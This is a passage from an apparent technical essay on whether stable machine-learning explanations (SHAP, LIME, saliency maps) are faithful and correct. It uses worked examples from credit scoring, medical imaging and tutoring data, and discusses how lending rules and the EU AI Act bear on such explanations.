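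The study covers one crop and only five historical comparisons. The 2024 comparison used just 22 environments to estimate the role of 16 overlapping measures, so some of the gap may be estimation error. Resampling would miss part of that error because it reuses the same trials and adds no data from other fields in the same year. The small number of environments can't account for the whole gap, though, because the results for average yield came from the same trials and carried over well. The explanations of grain moisture also carried over well, with medians of 0.91 for the average and 0.86 for the genetic slope. Detailed explanations can therefore last, but identifying the ones that do requires data from a later year.

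### When stability does limit error

The best reply to these cases is a theorem about selecting features in regression. Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann proved in 2010 that, under certain assumptions, the features a method selects consistently will include few false ones. Gan and colleagues trace the use of stability as a stand-in for reliability to research on this kind of feature selection.

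Their procedure, stability selection, draws a random half of the records and runs a selection method such as the lasso. It repeats this many times and keeps every feature that the method selected in at least a share $\pi$ of the halves. Let $p$ be the number of features, $q$ the average number selected from one half, and $V$ the number of irrelevant features that the procedure keeps. If $\pi$ is greater than one half, then

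$$\mathbb{E}[V] \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}.$$

With 1,000 features, 20 selections per half and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is $400/(0.8\times1000) = 0.5$, so the procedure will keep at most one false feature for every two studies, on average. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 raises the bound to 2. Keeping the threshold at 0.9 but selecting 100 features per half raises it to 12.5.

The proof follows an irrelevant feature through these steps:

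1. Assume that the method selects each irrelevant feature from a given half with probability at most $q/p$, or 0.02.
2. Divide the records into two halves with no records in common. The halves are independent, so the method selects the feature from both with probability at most $0.02^2 = 0.0004$.
3. To be kept, the feature must turn up in at least 90 percent of halves. It can then be missing from one half or the other in at most 20 percent of such divisions, so it must turn up in both halves in at least 80 percent of them.
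4. On average, the feature turns up in both halves in no more than 0.04 percent of divisions. The chance that this share reaches 80 percent is therefore at most $0.0004/0.8 = 0.0005$.
5. With at most 1,000 irrelevant features, the expected number kept is at most $1000\times0.0005 = 0.5$.

The first step matters most, and it rests on two assumptions. One is that the method is equally likely to select any irrelevant feature. The other is that it is no worse than guessing at telling relevant features from irrelevant ones. If both hold, no irrelevant feature is more likely to be selected than it would be if the 20 selections were made at random, and irrelevant features will rarely be selected twice. The assumptions effectively rule out the systematic errors that a stability test cannot detect.

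A version of the constant explanation shows what happens when the theorem's assumptions fail. Suppose a method always selects the first 20 columns of the dataset. All 20 are selected in every half, so they all pass the threshold. If they are all irrelevant, the procedure keeps 20 false features instead of the promised 0.5. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply to a method that favours some irrelevant features over others.

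Correlation can break the same assumption in a less obvious way. The lasso will select an irrelevant feature that is closely correlated with an important one far more often than an irrelevant feature that is correlated with nothing. If it selects the correlated feature in 98 percent of the halves of the data, stability selection will almost always keep that feature, which is enough to exceed the bound.

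In 2013, Rajen Shah and Richard Samworth derived a similar bound that needs neither assumption. It covers only the features that the method rarely selects, which here means from no more than 2 percent of halves, and it ensures that few of these will end up in the final selection by chance. It does not cover an irrelevant feature that the method selects nearly every time.

Most explanation methods lack even this limited guarantee. The theorem requires a clear definition of a false feature, which in a regression is one whose true weight is zero. SHAP usually gives every feature a score, and a feature the model uses belongs in an explanation of the model even if it is unrelated to the real-world outcome. The proof also requires the data to be split into halves that share no records. Models that differ only in their random seed share all their training records, and Gan and colleagues' training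 sets overlap heavily, so a chance pattern in the data can affect every run.

An analyst could meet some of these conditions by retraining the model on separate halves of the data and treating the top few features as the selection. The bound would still be loose for a typical lender, whose model has few features. With 20 features, four reasons per explanation and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is $16/(0.8\times20)=1$, so even if every assumption held, the stable list could contain one false reason on average.

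## Agreement between methods and direct tests of correctness

A stable explanation can still be wrong, because repeating an analysis cannot reveal an error that occurs every time. An analyst therefore needs other evidence that the explanation is correct. They can explain the same prediction with a different method and check whether the two explanations agree, or they can test the explanation against the model itself.

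### Two criteria for robust explanations

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose criteria that combine agreement between methods with the stability of each method. Let a case $z_i$ be an input together with the model's output. One method explains the case with $X(z_i)$ and another with $\hat X(z_i)$. A function $g$ converts the second explanation into the same form as the first, for example by turning SHAP values into a heat map, and $d$ is the distance between explanations.

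Their first criterion, explanatory robustness, concerns agreement. The two methods must give nearly the same explanation of the same case,

$$d\bigl(X(z_i),\,g(\hat X(z_i))\bigr) < \varepsilon_1,$$

and clearly different explanations of clearly different cases:

$$d'(z_i,z_j) > \gamma \;\Rightarrow\; d\bigl(X(z_i),\,g(\hat X(z_j))\bigr) > \varepsilon_2,$$

where $d'$ is the distance between cases. The demand for different explanations guards against methods that agree whatever the case. If two methods both gave every feature a score of 0.5 for every applicant, they would agree perfectly, but they would fail this part of the test.

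The other criterion, explanation method robustness, applies the same pair of demands to a single method:

$$d'(z_i,z_j) < \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d\bigl(X(z_i),X(z_j)\bigr) < \delta,$$

$$d'(z_i,z_j) > \varepsilon' \;\Rightarrow\; d\bigl(X(z_i),X(z_j)\bigr) > \delta'.$$

The upper line is input stability, and the lower line requires the method to respond to real differences. Schuster and Boge also state both criteria for whole models, so similar models must get similar explanations and different models must get different ones.

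Testing whether explanations change between cases and testing whether they change between models detect different faults. An edge detector can pass the first test because different pictures have different outlines, but it fails the second because its output doesn't depend on the model. Schuster and Boge count the weight-randomization tests of saliency maps as evidence of this second kind of failure.

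The distance between cases has to include the model's output as well as its input. Otherwise, a method could pass the test even if it gave the same heat map to two X-rays that look alike but get different diagnoses from the model.

Schuster and Boge want analysts to establish each method's robustness before comparing methods, since agreement between erratic methods could be coincidence. This order also saves analysts a separate test of whether the methods agree even when they explain different applicants. Suppose one method's explanations of two applicants are at least 0.5 apart, and the two methods agree to within 0.1 on each applicant. By the triangle inequality, one method's explanation of the first applicant and the other method's explanation of the second must be at least 0.4 apart.

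The demand for different explanations is too strict for some models. If a lender refuses everyone with an income below $30,000, two refused applicants with very different savings and payment histories should get the same reason. Schuster and Boge offer a weaker version, which only limits how often very different cases may get similar explanations:

$$\Pr\bigl[d(X(z_i),X(z_j)) < \Delta \,\big|\, d'(z_i,z_j) > \varepsilon'\bigr] < \lambda.$$

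For this lender, similar explanations would be common, so a correct method could fail the weaker version too. Schuster and Boge would relax the limit $\lambda$ further for known exceptions, but recognising an exception requires knowing how the model works, which is what the explanation is meant to show. The demand for similar explanations has the same weakness because it rejects correct explanations of the decision tree that switches from savings to payment history when an applicant reaches three years in a job.

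The criteria therefore work better as warning signs than as strict requirements. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that their study is purely conceptual. The experiments they cite show that failing a criterion is a bad sign, but do not show how often explanations that pass the criteria are correct.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose an analyst asks whether income or savings contributed more to a refusal, and that each of two methods answers such questions correctly 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability $0.7^2 = 0.49$ and both are wrong with probability $0.3^2 = 0.09$. They agree 58 percent of the time, and when they agree they are right with probability

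$$\frac{0.49}{0.49+0.09} \approx 0.84.$$

If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the probabilities of both being right and both being wrong each rise by $0.21\rho$, where 0.21 is $0.7\times0.3$. With a correlation of 0.8, they become 0.658 and 0.258, and the chance that an agreed answer is right is $0.658/0.916$, or 72 percent. In general, for two methods that are each right with probability $p$,

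$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{agree}) = \frac{p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)}{1-2(1-\rho)\,p(1-p)}.$$

| Correlation between errors | How often the methods agree | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 75% | 77% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 72% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% |

Two equally accurate methods agree more often when they tend to make the same errors, but their agreement is then weaker evidence that they are right. When they disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one is right, so each method's chance of being right falls to 50 percent.

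Agreement can even mean that an answer is less likely to be right. Each method might be right only 30 percent of the time on some kinds of questions, such as those about a rare feature that both tend to miss. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is then right only 16 percent of the time.

LIME and the version of SHAP that works with any model can share errors, although Schuster and Boge suggest that SHAP, LIME and saliency maps are, at first sight, prone to different ones. Both methods query the model on altered inputs and fit a weighted sum to the outputs. If some of those inputs are impossible, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history, the model's outputs for them may be meaningless, and both explanations will reflect the error. SmoothGrad and the simplified version of LIME that Agarwal and colleagues analysed are guaranteed to agree with enough samples,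 so their agreement adds no evidence.

An analyst can't measure how strongly two methods' errors are correlated without knowing the correct answers. A lender that finds SHAP and LIME agree about why it refused a loan therefore can't tell whether their shared explanation has an 84 percent or a 72 percent chance of being correct.

Explanation methods often disagree, as Gan and colleagues found on tabular data. Some disagreements are harmless because the methods measure different things. Suppose a model's score adds an applicant's income to twice her savings, and her savings are average but her income is 3 units above average. The gradient is 2 for savings and 1 for income, so a saliency map ranks savings first. The SHAP values are 0 for savings and 3 for income, so SHAP ranks income first. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures how a small change in each feature would affect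 her score, while SHAP measures how far each feature moved her score from the average.

Schuster and Boge avoid this problem by comparing only methods with the same explanatory goal. However, such methods may also share more assumptions, which would make their errors more likely to coincide.

### Chest X-rays and the choice of method

The choice of method can also change which model appears to have the most stable explanations. Elangovan and Ting took three image networks already trained on ordinary photographs and trained them to sort chest X-rays into five classes, including pneumonia, tuberculosis and Covid-19. They first kept most of each network fixed, then let more of its layers adjust to the X-rays.

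They measured how much the heat maps changed between the two stages for 2,430 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly at both. The heat maps came from two gradient-based methods: LayerCAM, which weights the gradient at each location separately, and Grad-CAM++, which gives each of the network's internal maps a single overall weight. The score is the Jaccard similarity of the highlighted pixels, which is the area a method highlighted at both stages divided by the area it highlighted at either stage.

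| Network | Stability with LayerCAM | Stability with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

The fully trained networks were about equally accurate, but InceptionV3 had the most stable explanations when tested with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 had the most stable when tested with Grad-CAM++. The two methods differed most for Covid-19, where InceptionV3 scored 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability is a property of the model and method together, and that researchers should test at least two methods with different mathematical foundations.

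The reversal supports that conclusion, but part of the difference between the two columns could arise because maps that highlight larger areas overlap more by chance. If two maps each highlight a random 80 percent of the pixels, their expected overlap is about 0.67. If they each highlight a random 40 percent, it is 0.25.

The networks also improved between the two stages, so a faithful map may have had to change. Keeping only the X-rays that every network classified correctly at both stages doesn't rule this out, because a network can reach the same diagnosis in a new way.

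Elangovan and Ting recommend DenseNet201 for settings where explanations matter, because its stability scores for LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ were almost equal. But two methods can be equally stable and still give different explanations. If, at both stages, LayerCAM highlighted the left lung and Grad-CAM++ highlighted the right, both methods would score 1 even though their explanations conflicted.

### Models whose workings are known

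Researchers can directly test whether a method explains models correctly by building models whose workings they know and checking whether the method recovers those workings. Schuster and Boge hold that consistency is in general the only available way to make explanations more trustworthy, because the correct explanation is usually unknown, but this is too pessimistic for explanations of a model.

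Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, did this early on with logistic regression. If $P$ is the predicted probability of an outcome, such as default, its log-odds are a simple sum:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = w_0 + w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d.$$

The researchers took $w_mx_m$ as the correct score for feature $m$. For example, if income has a weight of 0.5 and an applicant's income is 2 on the model's scale, its correct score is 1. They also used naive Bayes, another simple model whose log-odds are a sum of one term per feature.

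One study tested LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance (LPI) on 20 datasets. LPI replaces one feature of the record being explained with values from other records and averages the change in the model's output. To measure accuracy, the study compared each method's ranking of the features with the correct ranking. To measure input stability, it used the local Lipschitz estimate, where a lower value means the explanation changes less when the input changes.

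| Method | Rank correlation with the correct scores, logistic regression | Same, naive Bayes | Lipschitz estimate, logistic regression | Same, naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.50 | 0.55 | 2.17 | 2.62 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| LPI | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.90 |

LIME was by far the least stable method on this measure, but it was more accurate than SHAP, the most stable. On two other measures of accuracy, which compare scores instead of ranks, LIME came first for both types of model, although its lead over LPI was negligible on one of these measures.

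Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues conclude that stability and accuracy are separate properties that researchers should study separately. Three methods are too few to show that the two properties are unrelated in general, and LPI did fairly well on both. But the comparison is evidence against assuming that the more stable of two methods must be more accurate.

The stability test was crude. The researchers altered each input only three times, using random noise as large as the typical difference between two people in the dataset, so the altered cases were not near-identical to the original. They also treated a lower Lipschitz estimate as better, although the correct scores change with the input. In a logistic regression with weights of 2 and 0.5, changing the first feature by 0.1 changes its correct score by 0.2, a ratio of 2, so a method whose ratio never exceeded 0.2 for this model would be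 too stable.

The standard of accuracy is also open to dispute. The scores that Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues treat as correct depend on where each feature's scale starts, although they call these scores the only decomposition that the model uses. If a developer records age as years over 18 and adjusts the constant $w_0$ to match, every prediction stays the same. But if the weight on age is 0.1, the correct score for a 28-year-old falls from 2.8 to 1.

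This matters for SHAP, which measures each feature relative to its average. For the log-odds of a logistic regression, the exact SHAP value is $w_m(x_m-\bar x_m)$, where $w_m$ is the feature's coefficient and $\bar x_m$ is its average in the background data. An applicant with average income gets a SHAP value of 0 for income, even if the benchmark value is 1.

In the main experiment, the researchers rescaled numerical features to have an average of zero, which removes the difference for those features. They coded categories as ones and zeros, whose averages are not zero, so some of SHAP's apparent error may reflect a different starting point. Rescaling numerical features to run from 0 to 1 instead lowered LIME's rank correlation for logistic regression from 0.50 to 0.15, although the models' predictive performance barely changed.

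An explanation method that works well on a simple model may still fail on a complex one. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues recommend using tests on simple models to reject methods early, since a method that cannot explain a logistic regression is unlikely to explain a neural network.

### Removing features and retraining

Another test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (Padi, Morampudi and colleagues, 2026) uses both this test and a test of stability. Knowledge tracing predicts whether a student will answer the next question correctly, so that teaching software can adapt to what the student knows.

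The researchers trained XGBoost on two datasets from the tutoring platform ASSISTments, using 13 features such as problem difficulty and how often the student had answered correctly before. The 2012 dataset has about 2.6 million answers by 18,022 students, and the 2009 dataset has about 241,000 answers by 2,062 students. The researchers repeated the training 15 times on each dataset, changing the split of students and the seeds, and ranked the features by SHAP. The average rank correlations, including those between two ways of computing SHAP, were between 0.989 and 1.000.

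Such high stability is less surprising when the importances are far apart. In the 2012 data, the average importance was 0.594 for problem difficulty and 0.322 for past accuracy on the same skill, and the standard deviation between runs was below 0.01 for both. The runs also drew students from the same population, so their samples overlapped.

To test whether the feature ranking was faithful, the researchers removed the top features, retrained the model and compared the result with what they got by removing the same number of features at random. The table gives the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen correct answer as likelier to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50 percent.

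| Features removed | 2012: top features by SHAP | 2012: random features | 2009: top features by SHAP | 2009: random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7% | 77.7% | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| 1 | 73.3% | 76.7% | 76.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 71.5% | 75.7% | 73.9% | 77.2% |
| 5 | 64.7% | 75.0% | 69.3% | 76.2% |
| 9 | 56.8% | 68.8% | 59.4% | 71.0% |

At every step, removing the features ranked highest by SHAP reduced the model's performance more than removing random features. But beating a random choice is a weak test, and rankings by permutation importance and by XGBoost's built-in scores did about as well. In the 2012 data, removing the top seven features lowered performance to 58.6 percent when they were ranked by permutation importance and to 63.2 percent when they were ranked by SHAP. Padi and colleagues therefore claim only that the SHAP ranking is competitive with the alternatives.

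Padi and colleagues retrained the model because blanking out a feature in a finished model creates inputs unlike its training data, which could itself reduce accuracy. Retraining creates another problem, because the new model may use the remaining features differently. Suppose a dataset contains two identical copies of a student's past accuracy, and the original model uses only the first. A faithful explanation ranks the first copy at the top. When that copy is removed, the retrained model uses the second and predicts just as well, so the test makes the faithful explanation look wrong. Padi and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping features limit what the test can establish about any one of them.

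The removal test also helped find faults in the data preparation. In an early version, the researchers measured a skill's difficulty for each answer as the share of correct answers among all the other answers to that skill. Leaving out the current answer leaked whether it was correct. If 70 of 100 answers to a skill are correct, a correct answer gets a value of 69/99, or 0.697, and a wrong answer gets 70/99, or 0.707. A decision tree can separate the two perfectly by checking whether the value is below 0.70. The feature accounted for about 36 percent of the total importance, while the model's score on new students fell from about 77 to 63 percent. The removal test failed until the researchers fixed the error.

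The researchers found another leak in the 2009 data, which listed an answer several times if the question involved several skills. A student's recent accuracy could then include the answer that the model had to predict. With the duplicates in place, removing the second most important feature improved the predictions, a sign that something was wrong. After the researchers removed the duplicates, recent accuracy fell from first to fifth place, and they withdrew their earlier claim that the two datasets had very different rankings. A stability test would be a poor way to find such a leak, because the same duplicates can affect every run.

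Padi and colleagues warn that their results cover global rankings and don't show that the explanation for any one student is stable or faithful. For example, suppose recent accuracy has a SHAP value of 0.4 for Ana and 0 for Ben in one run, and 0 for Ana and 0.4 for Ben in the next. The average is 0.2 both times, so the global ranking stays the same even though both students' explanations have changed.

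The researchers illustrate their method with a student who had answered none of 21 questions correctly. The model gave her a 10.8 percent chance of getting the next one right, and SHAP attributed this mainly to her past accuracy. This explanation is plausible and is the kind a teacher would see, but the researchers present it as a hypothesis about the model because they did not repeat or test the explanations of individual students.

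### Intervening on the model

An analyst can avoid the problem with duplicates by keeping the finished model and changing its inputs. If an explanation attributes a refusal to low savings, the analyst can raise the recorded savings, run the model again and check whether the decision changes. With a language model, researchers can instead change the activations along a latent's direction, which they call steering, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the latent's description predicts.

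Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that researchers in mechanistic interpretability use such interventions to check that an explanation is faithful. In one of their examples, a group improved a language model's answers on tasks that needed regular expressions, a notation for searching text, by adjusting the related latents. In another, a model graded knee arthritis from X-rays by first predicting concepts that doctors had specified, and its performance improved significantly when experts corrected those predictions.

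Interventions often give less clear results. Lee and colleagues report that changing one latent may affect several behaviours, that the same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and that several latents may influence the same behaviour. In one case, a latent that seemed to control a model's refusals on chat-formatted text did not generalise to ordinary web text.

Researchers therefore also need to test whether the results of an intervention are stable. If steering works on 100 sentences in one format, that supports a claim about that format, and researchers have to try other formats before making a claim about the whole model.

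### When tests of faithfulness disagree

Direct tests of the same model can also contradict one another. Shanklin and colleagues compare three common measures of faithfulness. Let $s(x)$ be the strength of the model's support for its decision, and let $R$ be the set of features that an explanation names as reasons. Sufficiency measures how much support the decision loses if the model sees only those features:

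$$\text{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R}).$$

Comprehensiveness measures how much support it loses if the model sees everything except those features:

$$\text{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency, because its reasons should be enough to support the decision, and high comprehensiveness, because the decision should depend on those reasons.

A hypothetical model's refusal score starts at 0.1, rises by 0.5 if at least one of two credit records shows missed payments, and rises by 0.3 if the applicant has high debts. An applicant with high debts and missed payments on both records scores 0.9. Each of two explanations gives one reason for this score.

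| Reason named | Score with only this problem | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this problem | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments on the first record | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| High debts | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both calculated correctly here, but they rank the features differently. Missed payments rank above high debts on sufficiency because they raise the score most on their own. The order reverses on comprehensiveness because missed payments appear in two records, and removing them from one changes nothing while they remain in the other.

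The remaining measure, infidelity, checks whether the scores $\phi$ in an explanation predict how the output responds to changes in the input. If the analyst changes the input by a random amount $I$, it is

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I - [s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

and lower values are better. Its verdict depends on which changes the analyst tries. With the problem-free applicant as the reference, the SHAP values are 0.25 for each record of missed payments and 0.30 for debts. Suppose that a rival explanation gives 0, 0 and 0.30. If the analyst removes one problem at a time, the score falls by 0, 0 and 0.30, so the rival is perfect and SHAP has an average squared error of 0.042. If the analyst removes both records of missed payments together, the score falls by 0.50. SHAP predicts this exactly, while the rival predicts no change.

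Shanklin and colleagues report a proof that any two of the three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They analyse eight measures and find that these differ in which altered inputs are compared, what counts as a good result and how the results are combined. They attribute the disagreement to ambiguity in the explanations. A list of reasons could mean that the decision depends on those reasons or that they would be enough to produce it, and an analyst can't check the list without knowing which is meant.

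One of their examples comes from a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Late payments raise them by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each on its own. The method uses a form of SHAP that splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each interacting factor. A notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the lender had recorded the applicant's use of credit incorrectly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

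Direct tests are still useful despite the disagreement between measures. Anyone with access to the model can check a definite claim such as "removing the high debts would lower this score by 0.3". It is harder to check a vague claim, such as that debts were "important". An analyst who reports that an explanation is faithful should therefore state the explanation's claim about the model and which test it passed.

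### The claim that robust explanations become faithful

Lee and colleagues are more optimistic about stability, arguing that reproducible and robust interpretability "may ultimately yield faithfulness". If they are right, an analyst could rely more on stability and less on the contested measures of faithfulness.

One of their examples shows how robustness could help. A model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a grammatical gender for the doctor. It chooses the masculine, and researchers find a neuron (one of the network's internal units) that causes this choice. They want to know whether the neuron responds to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, both interpretations fit perfectly, and researchers can separate them only by using other sentences, such as one about a male nurse.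 An interpretation that also holds for those sentences is more likely to be correct.

This supports a standard of robustness across deliberately different cases, which is much more demanding than stability under small, irrelevant changes. Researchers could resample the original sentences a thousand times, and "responds to doctors" and "responds to men" would fit every sample equally well. The sentence about the male nurse is in effect a direct test of correctness, because the two interpretations predict different responses to it.

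The studies that measured both stability and faithfulness don't establish that one predicts the other. Padi and colleagues found a stable ranking that also passed a removal test, but they had no comparable unstable ranking to test alongside it. In the experiments of Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues, the most stable method was less accurate than the least stable one. Schuster and Boge suggest a study that could settle the question by measuring the robustness of explanations on benchmarks where the correct explanation is known, then checking how strongly robustness correlates with correctness.

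## What lending, medicine and the law need from an explanation

How stable an explanation has to be depends on whether it is about one model or about the world, and on how people will use it. The table shows what five common uses require.

| Use | Rerun stability | Input stability | Retraining stability | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a loan refusal | Yes | Only where the model treats similar applicants alike | No | Faithfulness to the model that decided |
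| Advice on getting a different outcome | No, if every version of the advice works | Yes, for small changes in the applicant's file | Yes, until she can reapply | A test that following the advice changes the decision |
| A clinician checking one prediction | Yes | Yes, for changes with no medical meaning | No, but clinicians should hear about updates | Faithfulness, and proven accuracy on similar patients |
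| An audit of one model for discrimination | Yes | Does not apply to a global explanation | No, but a new model needs a new audit | Direct tests of the model and its decisions |
| A scientific or policy claim | Yes | Does not apply to a global explanation | Yes, including on new data | Evidence about the world, often causal |

### Reasons for a loan refusal

American lenders must follow Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the rule on refusals, published with official comments in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the reasons a lender gives a refused applicant must be specific and must be the principal ones. Telling her that her score was too low is not enough. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and a lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out a principal reason. According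 to the official comments, there is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

Neither the rule nor the comments mention stability, but a lender can't meet the accuracy requirement unless its explanations are somewhat stable. In Hwang and colleagues' study, two runs of SHAP for the applicant, Alice, produced top-three lists with no feature in common. If a lender sent her whichever list came out first, the reasons she received would depend on chance.

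The rule does allow more than one way of choosing reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who barely passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose she scores 40 points for payment history and 10 for savings. Applicants who barely passed average 60 and 15, so her largest shortfall is in payment history, at 20 points against 5 for savings. All applicants average 55 and 30, so by that comparison her largest shortfall is in savings, at 20 points against 15 for payment history. Each method would give the same result on every run, but switching between them would change the reasons without any change in the model, so the lender should settle on one in advance.

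Input stability can conflict with the rule when a lender has a minimum age. The comments on the rule require a lender that automatically refuses minors to give age as the reason, so a refused applicant who turns 18 tomorrow must get a different reason from one who turned 18 yesterday.

The reasons don't have to stay the same after retraining, because the rule concerns what the lender's system scored, but they do have to come from the model that made the decision. If the notice leaves the reasons out, an applicant has 60 days to ask for them, and the lender then has 30 days to supply them. A lender that retrains every month could have replaced the model three times by then. To reproduce the explanation, it would need to keep the old model, the background records and the explainer's random seed.

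Caraker and colleagues object that the notice could then change even if only the training seed changed. They propose averaging explanations over many models, but this could break the rule, because the notice might name a factor that the lender's own model never scored.

Sepúlveda, Baesens and Verdonck at KU Leuven have started to build a standard test for this field. *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* compares credit models by stability as well as the usual accuracy. The researchers change the data and measure how much SHAP's rankings shift, for whole models and for individual applicants.

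One of their measures, sequential rank agreement, compares several feature rankings from the top down and records how much the positions vary. Another, the coefficient of variation, divides a score's standard deviation by its average. A feature with an average importance of 0.200 and a standard deviation of 0.020 has a coefficient of 0.1. If the average is 0.002 and the standard deviation is 0.001, the coefficient is 0.5, although such a minor feature would rarely appear in a refusal notice. For individual applicants, they use a new score, the Stability Measure for Local Interpretability.

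Sepúlveda and colleagues tested models on artificial and real credit data and concluded that predictive performance alone does not make a model reliable. The abstract that the University of Edinburgh's business school has published doesn't include figures or the names of the most stable models, so lenders can't yet use the benchmark to choose between models.

### Advice on getting a different outcome

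A lawful refusal notice may give the applicant little useful advice. The CFPB's commentary allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's was too short or how long would be enough.

A lender's advice to an applicant should still work when the applicant reapplies, which may take a while because saving money or paying off a debt takes time. If the lender retrains its model four times before then, and each retraining has an independent 10 percent chance of making the advice useless, the advice has a $0.9^4$, or about 66 percent, chance of still working. Stable training would help, but the lender could also promise to accept anyone who follows its advice within a year, whatever the new model predicts.

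Rerun stability matters less here. The applicant might be advised to pay off a credit card in one run and to add to her savings in another. If either step would get her the loan, the difference does her no harm, and she may prefer to have both options.

An applicant's file will change in small ways while she follows the lender's advice, so the advice should still work if her account balance moves by a few dollars. Fokkema and colleagues' theorem means advice can't always change gradually from one applicant to the next. A lender can instead state the range of circumstances in which the advice works, as Günther and colleagues propose with their explanation cards.

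### A clinician checking one prediction

Suppose a model diagnoses cancer from an X-ray, and its heat map highlights a suspicious shadow in 60 percent of runs and a rib in the rest. A clinician who sees one map has a 60 percent chance of finding support for the diagnosis. If she can run it up to three times and stops when the map highlights the shadow, her chance rises to $1-0.4^3$, or about 94 percent, although nothing about the patient or the model has changed. Clinicians should therefore not check a diagnosis against a map that lacks rerun stability.

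If the hospital repeats the X-ray with the patient standing slightly differently, the map should stay much the same, provided the model relies on the same evidence. But the diagnosis can be wrong even when the map is stable, as Zhang and colleagues showed in experiments with altered X-rays.

A clinician who uses an explanation map to check a single prediction doesn't need it to match the map from a retrained model. But if she has learned from hundreds of patients what the maps look like when the model is right, an update that changes them could mislead her. Hospitals should tell clinicians when an update changes the explanations.

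### Audits and scientific claims

An audit of a lender's current model only has to describe that model. If a regulator wants to know whether the lender's training process tends to produce discriminatory models, it would have to examine many models from that process. This would also stop the lender from picking a random seed that happens to produce a favorable model. In either case, the auditor should not rely on feature importance alone. She can compare refusal rates between groups, or change the zip code in recorded applications and count how many decisions change.

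A claim about a disease has to hold when the model is retrained, and the rankings of blood pressure by Matijevic and Yau's networks did not. Researchers should also check the claim on patients from other hospitals and later years, because an explanation can stay the same under resampling and still fail on new data, as some of the maize explanations did.

A policy claim needs an experiment or other causal evidence as well as a stable explanation. Even if income ranks first in every model and every dataset, and so helps to predict default, giving borrowers more money might not prevent default.

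### What the EU's AI Act requires

In the European Commission's text of the EU's AI Act, Article 86 applies when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects someone. If that person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

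*Article 13*, in the European Commission's text, covers what developers must tell the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations must be able to interpret the output. The instructions must state how accurate and robust the system is, where robustness is a property of the system's performance, not of its explanations. They must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable".

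Neither article requires explanations to be stable. Article 86 doesn't explicitly require them to be accurate either, although an explanation that misdescribes a decision would hardly be meaningful. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. On that reading, a bank would struggle to defend an explanation that changed every time it ran the software.

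Caraker and colleagues argue that Article 13 requires developers to disclose instability across training seeds, as a known circumstance that may lead to risks. They cite the clause on accuracy and robustness, but the wording about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights is in the next clause. Retraining can change a model's explanations without making it less accurate, so the clause on risks is a better basis for their argument, for example if a developer knows that lenders use the explanations to look for discrimination.

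The EU has postponed Article 13 along with most other rules on high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. According to the law firm Cobalt, the earlier date applies to creditworthiness assessment and the later one to medical devices.

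Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the EU did not postpone, so it appears to have applied since the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. It is uncertain how much people can use it before December 2027, because the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The right also covers only systems listed in Annex III, so a patient can't invoke it merely because a medical device used AI.

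### Trusting predictions without explanations

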